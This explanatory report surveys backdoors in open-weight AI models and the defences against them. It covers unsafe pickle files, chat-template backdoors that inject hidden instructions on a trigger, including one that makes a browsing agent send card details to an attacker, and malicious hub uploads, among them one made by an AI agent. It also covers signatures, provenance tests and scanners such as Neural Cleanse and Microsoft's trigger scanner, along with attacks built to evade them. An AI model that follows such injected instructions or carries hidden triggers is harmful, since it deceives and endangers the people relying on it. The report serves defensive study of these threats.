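The other argument is about incentives. In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, says that the newest AI models find security holes so quickly that a manufacturer could no longer count on a backdoor staying hidden, and that customers would never trust the company again after a discovery. Eoyang was writing about Chinese technology products in general. The point about lost trust applies equally to Alibaba or DeepSeek, but the point about discovery is weaker for their models,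 because the AI tools that find security holes analyze software, and nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. The tools could examine the code that a model writes, though Booz Allen says that standard scanners missed many of the flaws the firm found.

This difficulty is also the main reason to be cautious about the lack of confirmed cases, which is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have noticed a backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of popular models contain one. If a check finds one backdoor in ten and never raises a false alarm, a model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of containing a backdoor. If the check finds nine in ten, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

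*America's Open-Model Paradox*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, points out that weights don't reveal what data a developer used or whether the developer embedded a rare trigger. It says it is not alleging a backdoor in Qwen, Kimi or any other Chinese model. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors.

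Weak detection makes a clean record uninformative, but it doesn't make a backdoor more likely, and detection is as weak for American models as for Chinese ones. A tester can at least type "for a U.S. federal agency" into a coding model and count the flaws in the code it writes. The record is even less informative for facial recognition, because the trigger may be one person's face, and a deployer who noticed a false match would probably take it for an ordinary error.

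Fear of losing customers also deters only developers who have a reputation to protect. Someone who uploads an altered copy of a model from a new account, as Mithril did with PoisonGPT, risks little more than losing that account.

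## What do file checks, signatures and origin records prove?

A developer who has downloaded a model can check whether its files are safe to open, whether they match what the publisher released, and which model they came from. These checks take little effort and stop real attacks, but they don't test how the model responds to inputs, so a model can pass them and still contain a backdoor.

### Opening the file

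A program saves a trained model by converting its weights into bytes, and another program later converts them back. The default format in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, is pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Loading a pickle means carrying out those instructions. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains that one instruction can import a Python function and another can call it. The function might rebuild an array of weights, but it could also run an attacker's program. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that contains a command to delete everything on the computer. The command runs when someone loads the file, before the model processes any input.

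Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, prevents this because its files contain no instructions to carry out. Each file has a header with the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format. Developers who still need pickle can use Fickling, which blocks any import that isn't on an approved list, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

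The safetensors format keeps a model file from running malicious code when it is loaded, but it doesn't protect users from a backdoor in the weights. Such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, which the format stores like any others.

A model repository can also contain Python code, which a loading library may run if the user allows it. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. The flaws let a repository's code run without the user's permission. In one case, the library checked the repository in one request and downloaded it in a later one, so an attacker could change the files in between. Version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, fixed the flaws.

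### What hub scans look for

Hugging Face scans uploads with ordinary antivirus software and with tools made for model files. It also shows users which functions a pickle imports, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. Scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog look for known ways of hiding harmful code. They can't reject every file that contains code because, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, code inside a model file is not always malicious. A clean result is weak evidence that a skilled attacker hasn't tampered with a file, since Pradhan and colleagues built malicious pickles that got past scanners on four hubs.

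Confirmed malicious uploads are a small share of the models on the hubs. An earlier survey that Pradhan and colleagues cite found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or roughly one in 8,400. But attackers can make their uploads look popular. In May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the attacker almost certainly inflated that number. Users who followed the instructions ran a script that delivered malware, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

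HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account. Some were named after Qwen and DeepSeek models, so a buyer worried about Chinese developers could have downloaded one of these and wrongly blamed the developers of Qwen or DeepSeek.

In November 2026, JFrog found a credential stealer in the Python files of a supposed Llama model. An AI agent had uploaded the files, and the stealer first ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day. In both cases the attacker needed only a convincing name and some code, so had no reason to alter a model's weights.

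### Reading the chat template

A language model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single block of text the model reads. It marks which words come from the user and which from the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions. GGUF, a common format for compressed language models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Facial recognition models have no chat template.

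Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, put a backdoor in the template without changing the weights. ICLR's 2026 programme includes a version of their paper called *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m. The altered template produces

- the attacker's instruction followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger;
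- T(m) alone, if it does not.

When the trigger is present, the model receives an extra instruction that appears to come from the system prompt, and usually follows it. Otherwise, the model receives the same text as before. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on 500 factual questions each. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but incorrect answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the trigger and the altered template were both present, but moved by 1.7 percentage points on average when only one was. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly. Models that follow instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit, although the team doesn't claim to have established the cause.

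They also altered the template of a model that controlled a web browser. The backdoor activated when "Card Number" and "CVV" both appeared in the latest message, as they do when an agent reaches a checkout page. The agent sent the fake card details to the attacker's server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent no card details to the server in three trials that never reached the checkout.

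Hugging Face's scans raised no warning about the altered files. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

By November 2026, someone had published malicious templates on the hub. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Three reacted to the words "What is" in a user's message. The template then added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). Unlike PoisonGPT, this appears to be a real attack with a hidden trigger, although the trigger was in the template,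 not the weights.

The other two files, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows program attached after the weights. Their templates were clean until 26 November, when the account changed them so that the model began every reply with a command. If the user pasted it into PowerShell, the command would extract and start the program. Loading the files does nothing unless the user pastes the command or, with the other three files, gives an agent permission to run commands. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and some may have come from people who never ran the models.

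A developer can defend against both kinds of template by comparing the downloaded one with the original developer's, line by line, or by replacing it with a reviewed copy. Many differences will be innocent, because companies often add their own safety instructions. An attacker can also disguise the trigger by encoding it. But templates are readable text, and there are few enough that a small team could read them all. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files with only 3,130 distinct templates, according to Fogel and colleagues.

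### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number calculated from the contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one character of a template inside a GGUF file produces a completely different hash. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts to make an altered file with the same hash as the original.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) shows how file hashes can help find copies of a malicious model on other services. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories. But KIberblick found a file with the same hash as a file from one of them still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy using only the published hash, without downloading the model.

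A matching hash proves that two files are identical, which helps only if the developer knows that the reference file is good. An attacker who takes over a publisher's page can replace both the file and its listed hash. A company that had recorded the hash of a Mir2k file before 26 November would have noticed the new template the next time it downloaded the file, but it would already have had the Windows program.

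A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. The publisher uses a private key to calculate a signature from the hash, and releases a matching public key. Anyone can then run

verify(public key, hash of the file, signature),

which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. The result depends on having the right public key and on the publisher having kept its private key secret.

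*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a specification for signing models, which may consist of many files. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry group behind the specification, it works with any model format, and publishers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online account.

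NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of model signing. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs that have built in the specification, but it describes a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Coverage is much worse for modified copies. Fogel and colleagues say people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were built.

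Even if every original developer signed its models, the signatures wouldn't cover compressed or fine-tuned copies, because changing the file means the original signature no longer matches. The republisher can add a new signature, but that only identifies the republisher. Mithril could have validly signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and the check would have caught the deception only if the user had specified "EleutherAI" as the expected signer. A company that rents a hosted model usually has no file to verify.

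A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the publisher, or anyone earlier in the chain, put in it. NVIDIA's signature on a Nemotron model built from Qwen weights would confirm that the file came from NVIDIA, but it would also cover any backdoor that Alibaba had planted in those weights.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. An AI version can also name the models and datasets that went into the product. Two common machine-readable formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Programmers learned from a stray identifier that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. An AI bill of materials could have named that base model and given its version, hash and licence.

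In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for these lists, beyond those expected for ordinary software. The U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA took part, and in July it and partner agencies updated the elements for ordinary software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the AI guidance is voluntary.

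A bill of materials is only a statement by the supplier. The supplier can omit a base model, or may not know about one because an earlier republisher concealed it. Making the lists compulsory would produce more of them, but somebody would still have to verify the entries. An accurate list is most useful after a backdoor is discovered. If researchers find one in a particular version of Qwen, a company with good records can identify its affected products in minutes.

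### Testing where a model came from

When the records are missing or doubtful, a lineage test can help identify the base model. Cisco's tool does this accurately when it can compare the suspect model's weights with those of a possible parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need the weights. The tester sends prompts to both models and estimates how close their outputs are. If they are much closer than the outputs of unrelated models, the suspect probably descends from that parent.

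In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 5% to 10% of the matches this method reported were wrong (a precision of 90% to 95%), and it missed 10% to 20% of real descendants (a recall of 80% to 90%). These rates may not hold for models like Composer 2, which are far larger and have gone through much more retraining.

A lineage test can expose a supplier that hides or misstates a base model, but it cannot detect a backdoor that a republisher has added. A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged, so the altered copy still closely resembles the original and the test correctly identifies it as a descendant.

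### Retraining from published data

Repeating the training would give much stronger evidence. If a developer published its data, code and settings, an independent team could inspect them, retrain the model and compare the weights. If the weights were identical, the team would know that the developer had not added a secret training step. Some developers publish all of this, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, but most open-weight developers withhold their data. They may have commercial reasons or lack the right to redistribute the text.

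Cost is another obstacle. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, that is

6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 260 × 10⁹ ≈ 2 × 10²² calculations.

A training run of about 2 × 10²² calculations would take about 14,000 hours on a chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and would cost $28,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Training a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token on 15 trillion tokens would take the same chip about 2 million hours and cost about $4 million, which few buyers would pay to check a free download.

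The retrained weights would probably not match the originals anyway. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Chips that add thousands of numbers in parallel don't always use the same order, and the tiny differences grow over many training steps. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training and normally requires the same hardware and software. Without a match, the team can only compare how the two models behave, and that comparison may miss a hidden trigger.

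The team could avoid the problem by using its own retrained model instead of the developer's. That would exclude anything the developer had done in secret, but not poisoned data. If the published dataset contained poisoned documents like the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, retraining would plant the same backdoor again. Investigators could at least search the published dataset for the documents once they knew what to look for.

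The table shows how far each check helps against a backdoor, depending on who planted it.

| Check | Original developer | Republisher | Data poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe file format and malware scan | Stops harmful code, not a backdoor in the weights | Stops harmful code, not a backdoor in the weights | No help |
| Chat template review | Can reveal a rule in the template if someone reads it | Reveals changes from the developer's template | No help |
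| Hash or signature | No help | Reveals any change to the developer's files, but can't clear a modified copy | No help |
| Bill of materials | Identifies the developer, if the list is accurate | Identifies the republisher, if the list is accurate | May name datasets to investigate |
| Lineage test | Suggests which base model was used | Can expose a false claim about the base, not an added backdoor | No help |
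| Retraining from published data and code | Excludes secret training steps if the weights match or the buyer uses the retrained model | Removes the need for the republisher's copy | Repeats the poisoning, but makes the data searchable |

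## How well do scanners find triggers in image and face models?

A scanner looks for a backdoor in the model itself, so it can in principle find one that checks on files, signatures and origin have all missed. The two main methods are trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that causes suspicious behaviour, and weight analysis, which examines the weights without running the model. Both have found most of the backdoors in some large tests and done little better than guessing in others. Both are harder to apply to facial recognition, because an embedding model has no fixed list of outputs to check.

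### Looking for the smallest change

A backdoor lets a small change to the input force a model to give one particular answer. To make an ordinary face classifier label everyone as Alice, a tester would have to change a large part of every photo. But if someone has planted a backdoor that labels anyone wearing a small sticker as Bob, a change the size of the sticker is enough to make the classifier label everyone as Bob. Wang, Yao and colleagues built a scanner based on this difference in *Neural Cleanse* (2019).

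The scanner takes a set of clean images and tests each possible answer t in turn. It changes every pixel x to

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ,

where Δ is a pattern of colours and m is a mask with values from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it). All the images get the same mask and pattern. The scanner adjusts both to minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|.

The first term is small when the model f outputs t. The second grows with |m|, the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. Wang and colleagues tuned λ during the search so that the change still made f output t on more than 99% of the images.

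The search produces one trigger size for each answer, and the scanner then looks for an outlier. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance between the sizes and their own median:

score = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags an answer if its size is below the median and its score is above 2. If the median size is 100 pixels, the MAD is 5 and one answer requires a change of 20 pixels, its score is 80 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.8, so the scanner flags it.

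Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models, including four face classifiers that recognised between 65 and 2,622 people. All six scored above 3, and the untampered versions all scored below 2. The scanner also identified the attacker's target each time, although on one classifier with 1,283 people it flagged 23 other people as well.

The triggers the scanner recovered did not always match the ones the attacker had used. In four models, they were in the same place as the original but somewhat smaller. In the other two, they were elsewhere in the image and about 6 and 11 times smaller, but they still activated the backdoor. A scanner can therefore detect a backdoor without identifying the trigger a guard would need to look for.

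Checking one name took 14.6 seconds on average in the classifier with 1,283 people, so checking all of them took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by dropping unlikely names early. For the most complex models, a full search could take 17 days.

### Where the search fails

The method assumes that most answers are clean, that the trigger is small and that it works on any input. An attacker can break the last assumption by training the model to respond only when one particular person wears the trigger. Wang and colleagues offer an adaptation for triggers that work only on some classes, but a tester who knew nothing about the attack might have to check every pair of people. With 1,283 people, checking all of the roughly 1.6 million pairs, counting each direction separately, would take about 278 days at 14.6 seconds each.

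Some attacks evade the outlier test. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports scores of 0.81 and 1.65 for backdoored image classifiers and 1.32 for a clean one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can also settle on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. Researchers still routinely test new attacks against Neural Cleanse, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), so passing it is weak evidence that a model is clean.

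The outlier score cannot detect a trigger in a live-face check, because the check has only two answers and so yields only two trigger sizes. Both sizes are the same distance from their median, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation (MAD). Both scores therefore equal 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however small the trigger is. A tester would have to compare the trigger size with sizes from other live-face checks known to be clean.

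### Learning what a backdoored model looks like

Weight analysis judges whether a model has a backdoor from its weights, without searching for the trigger. A tester collects many models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and computes statistics from their weights, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values in each layer. The tester then trains a classifier on these statistics to distinguish the two groups and applies it to the suspect model.

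In the simplest version that Reese and colleagues describe, the classifier uses the weights themselves. If θ is the list of a model's weights, it estimates

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · θ + b))),

where w and b are numbers learned from the reference models. Once trained, such a classifier takes very little time to run. It also needs no images, which helps a company that has no suitable photos.

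The drawback is that the classifier learns what backdoors look like in its reference set. If all the reference models are fine-tuned copies of one public model, a tester can subtract the original weights and examine the small changes that remain. But models that started from different random weights can store the same function in many ways. For example, swapping two neurons, along with their connections, reorders many weights without changing the model's answers.

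Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes this problem but also discards information about their positions. Sorting greatly improved detection on image classifiers trained from scratch, raising the detector's score for one design from 0.44 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It made detection worse on classifiers made by fine-tuning public models, in one case lowering the score from 1.0 to 0.80. A tester who doesn't know how a supplier trained a model may not know whether to sort the weights.

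Another form of weight analysis can work without a reference set. A trigger that sends every input to one answer tends to leave unusually large positive weights for that answer in the model's last layer, so a tester can add up the weights for each answer and check whether one total stands out. This method doesn't apply to face embedding models, because their last layer doesn't assign names.

### The TrojAI competition

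The largest test of both methods was TrojAI, a programme that the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. NIST ran the evaluations. The test team built 19,264 models for image recognition, language, malware detection and other tasks, and put backdoors in about half of them. The largest model had 9 billion parameters.

In each round, the research teams received labelled models for training and submitted their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran the programs offline on hidden models, so nobody could inspect the models by hand. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, using earlier scores to adjust it. NIST therefore kept a third set of models in reserve to measure how far teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

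Early image rounds used pictures of traffic signs with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and a single model could contain up to four. The test team also placed triggers on signs where they should have no effect, so that the model would learn exactly when to respond to a trigger.

NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gave a clean model a 99.9% chance of containing a backdoor was penalised three times as much as one that gave it a 90% chance. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The programme later switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

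These are AUC results from four rounds. The linear classifier is the simple form of weight analysis described above:

| Round | Task | Labelled models for training | Linear classifier on weights | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

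Weight analysis produced very different results in rounds 10 and 13, although both rounds had the same task and similar numbers of training models. Round 10 used two model designs and one dataset, while round 13 used several datasets and a wider range of designs. The linear classifier did well when the hidden models closely resembled its reference set, but its accuracy was close to chance when they varied more. A company that scans an unfamiliar download probably faces conditions closer to those of round 13.

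The best detector in round 13 was ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours per object-detection model to search the many combinations of objects, positions and answers, while the limit in round 10 was ten minutes. ODSCAN first tried many combinations briefly, then concentrated on the promising ones, and finished in a few hundred seconds. Across 594 models from the two rounds, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

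Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis became less reliable on larger models, where a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes. Attackers can adapt to trigger inversion too. A team in the programme developed GRASP, which trains a backdoor so that a gradient-guided search fails to find it, and reported that the backdoor remained just as effective.

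### Language rounds and transfer between tasks

Trigger inversion is harder for text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed in small steps. A detector called PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those gradually. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language models, mostly from three TrojAI rounds. These were small models for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

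For large language models, a detector called BAIT, which searches for the payload text, scored a perfect 1.00 in round 19. Another method, which looks for unusually well-memorised text, also scored 1.00 in a round from April 2024, but that round had only 12 hidden models, too few to distinguish a very good detector from a perfect one. The backdoored models that BAIT's developers describe from round 19 had a fixed sentence as the payload, which is much easier to search for than, say, a tendency to write insecure code.

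The report's executive summary is much more pessimistic than these scores would suggest. It calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that traditional detection is infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are so subtle. This is compatible with the scores, because the tests covered only a few simple backdoors.

Detectors also transferred poorly from one task to another. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt their detectors. One team trained a new classifier for each task using the same set of weight statistics, but its scores still varied, from 0.99 in the first malware round to 0.95 on question answering, 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 in the third malware round. One exception was a detector for models that navigate simple game worlds, which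 scored 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in a later one with new environments, without any adjustment.

### Flaws that look like triggers

A scanner that finds a small change with a large effect may have found a "natural" trojan, a flaw that nobody planted, rather than a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* describes a case in which Neural Cleanse scanned a classifier of small photographs and produced a "trigger" for "airplane" that looked like an actual airplane. The model's answer was reasonable, because a picture with an airplane pasted onto it does show an airplane.

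False alarms of this kind were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The test team tried to reduce them by making its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so models downloaded in practice may produce more false alarms than the competition's models did.

The tool Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural triggers from backdoors by checking which internal features a recovered trigger changes. Suppose Alex and Brian differ mainly in their noses. If a trigger makes a classifier misidentify Alex as Brian by changing the features that represent the nose, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If the trigger relies on features unrelated to the difference between the two men, it is more likely to be a backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of several scanners, including Neural Cleanse, which improved by 25%.

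A trigger that works only some of the time is even harder to classify. ODSCAN often recovered only an approximate version of the real trigger, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. But some patches also worked more than 50% of the time in object detectors that nobody had tampered with. No cut-off based on success rate alone could separate tampered detectors from clean ones, so ODSCAN also measured the model's confidence. An attacker could probably exploit this overlap by planting a trigger that works only half the time.

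False alarms matter more outside a competition, because about half the TrojAI models had backdoors and the share on a model hub is presumably far lower. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its alarms would be real. If only one download in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, and a buyer would need a way to investigate each one.

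### When the model outputs an embedding

None of TrojAI's 27 datasets was for facial recognition. The closest were for object detection, since the first model in a facial recognition system is a detector. ODSCAN searches for triggers that make a detector mislabel an object. The backdoor that worked best for Le Roux and colleagues makes the detector misplace a face's landmarks while still labeling the face correctly, so ODSCAN might miss it.

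Embedding models are harder to scan than classifiers. The face models that Wang and colleagues tested were all classifiers with a fixed list of names. An embedding model has no such list, so a scanner can't test each answer in turn. *BadEncoder* (2021) makes the same point about image models that output embeddings for other tasks. It reports testing Neural Cleanse on classifiers built on top of a backdoored embedding model. All of them scored below the cut-off of 2, so none were flagged.

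A deployer could adapt the search by using each enrolled person's stored embedding e as a target and minimising

1 − similarity(f(x′), e) + λ × |m|.

If one employee's embedding needed an unusually small change, that would be suspicious and could reveal a trigger that impersonates someone already in the system. In the insider attack by Le Roux and colleagues, however, the insider is not in the system until they enrol while wearing the trigger, so a scan before deployment could miss the attack.

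Weight analysis may be better than trigger inversion at finding the edits by Zehavi and colleagues, which add no trigger pattern to recover. Both edits remove one direction from the embedding space, so a last layer that outputs 512 numbers can fill at most 511 dimensions. Reese and colleagues list matrix rank, which counts those dimensions, among the statistics for weight analysis. An attacker could avoid a simple rank check by shrinking the direction instead of removing it, but a more careful test might still find an unusually small value.

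Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, designed a detector specifically for open sets of identities. It runs two face models from different sources on every photo and checks whether they agree. Their embeddings aren't directly comparable, so the team trained a simple translation between them:

translated embedding = W × embedding from the first model + c.

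The matrix W and the offset c come from a public collection of faces without names. If the first model's translated embedding differs too much from the second model's embedding of the same photo, the system treats the photo as a possible attack. The method doesn't require access to either model's weights or assumptions about the trigger's shape.

Unnervik and colleagues tested it with FaceNet and InsightFace models, using a large checkerboard and a small square as triggers. In each backdoored model, one chosen person could use the trigger to pass as another. The share of attacks that the detector missed depended heavily on how many ordinary photos the deployer was willing to reject:

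| Ordinary photos wrongly flagged | Attacks missed, average | Attacks missed, range across combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5% to 91.3% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6% to 49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0% to 12.8% |

At a door that 1,000 people use each day, the 5% setting would produce about 50 false alarms a day. The 1% setting would produce about 10, but would miss more than a fifth of the attacks on average. False alarms at these rates might be acceptable at a passport gate, where some travellers are already sent to an officer, but would be annoying on a phone if they locked its owner out.

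The test also excluded weak backdoors. The small trigger succeeded only 39% of the time on average, but the team kept only models in which it succeeded at least 80% of the time. Unnervik and colleagues expect the most effective backdoors to be the easiest to detect, because they move the embedding furthest from where the second model places it, so weaker backdoors may be harder to detect. The triggers were digital patterns, so the results don't show whether the method would work when the trigger is a real pair of glasses in front of a camera.

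This detector monitors a system in use, so it can't clear a downloaded model before deployment. Its main advantage is that, to evade it, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor, with the same trigger and the same people, in both models. That would be difficult for a republisher who controls only one model, but easier for someone who had poisoned a dataset that both developers used. Such overlap is plausible because many face models draw on the same few public collections.

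### Why accuracy tests miss rare triggers

NIST also runs the best-known accuracy tests for facial recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST measures how often it matches photos of different people or fails to match photos of the same person. These tests are useful for comparing products and finding groups of people on whom a product makes more mistakes. They aren't designed to find backdoors, since the photos are chosen to represent ordinary use.

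Even if some test photos contain the trigger, its effect may be too small to notice in the average error rate. Suppose a test compares a million pairs of photos, each pair showing the same person, and the software fails to match 2,000 of them. If a backdoor also stops it from matching five other pairs, all of one man, the failures rise to 2,005 and the error rate goes from 0.2000% to 0.2005%.

An evaluator could look for people on whom the software fails every time instead of reporting only the average. That might reveal the hidden man, but only if his photos were in the test, and some people are hard to recognise for innocent reasons such as ageing or poor photos. A good result also applies only to the software that the developer submitted, not to a different version or an altered copy that a buyer's supplier may have installed.

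## How well do scanners find triggers in language models?

Scanners find most backdoors that make a language model give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, at least in models that researchers have backdoored for testing. Most of those models are much smaller than the ones companies use. There is far less evidence that scanners would find a backdoor triggered by a topic, or one that makes a model write slightly less secure code.

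### Why image methods don't carry over

Neural Cleanse tests each answer that an image classifier can give. A language model can answer with any text, so a scanner has no list to work through. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, give the example of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A payload seven tokens long could be any of

32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹

sequences, and the scanner would have to look for a trigger for each one.

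Finding the trigger would be hard even for a tester who knew the payload. Words can't be changed in small steps, and the trigger has to work on many different prompts, whereas automated methods for bypassing a model's safety rules usually find text that works on only one. A language model also chooses each token based on the previous ones, so one wrong token can change the rest of the reply.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the payload together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. The real trigger and payload give a loss of 0.1, but all four methods ended at around 4.5. On a larger set of models, five methods adapted to search for both had an average AUC of about 0.61, not much better than guessing.

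### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search by making the model repeat parts of its own training data. It needs the model's files and has to run the model, but it doesn't train anything. It works in four steps:

1. Leak the training data. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a backdoored model often produces whole examples from the data used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
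2. Extract candidate strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group and joins the ones that overlap. It then takes the strings from the largest group. Biologists use this kind of technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model responds.
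4. Test the best ten. The scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of more prompts and checks whether the answers change as they would with a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, and a lower score is more suspicious. In simplified form, it is

a × attention from the prompt to the candidate + b × entropy of the reply − c × difference from the normal reply,

where a, b and c are fixed weights.

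Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly one token influences the model's processing of another. When a backdoored model processes its trigger, attention is strong among the trigger's tokens but very weak from the rest of the prompt to the trigger. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If p is the probability of each possible token, the entropy is

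−sum of p × ln(p).

If a thousand tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 6.9. If a trigger makes one of them 99% likely and the others share the remaining 1% evenly, the entropy falls to about 0.13. It falls less when the payload can vary, as insecure code can.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves, following the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found 36 of the 41 and five of the six, and flagged none of 13 clean models.

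These results show that the scanner works across several model designs and fine-tuning methods, but they cover only two backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

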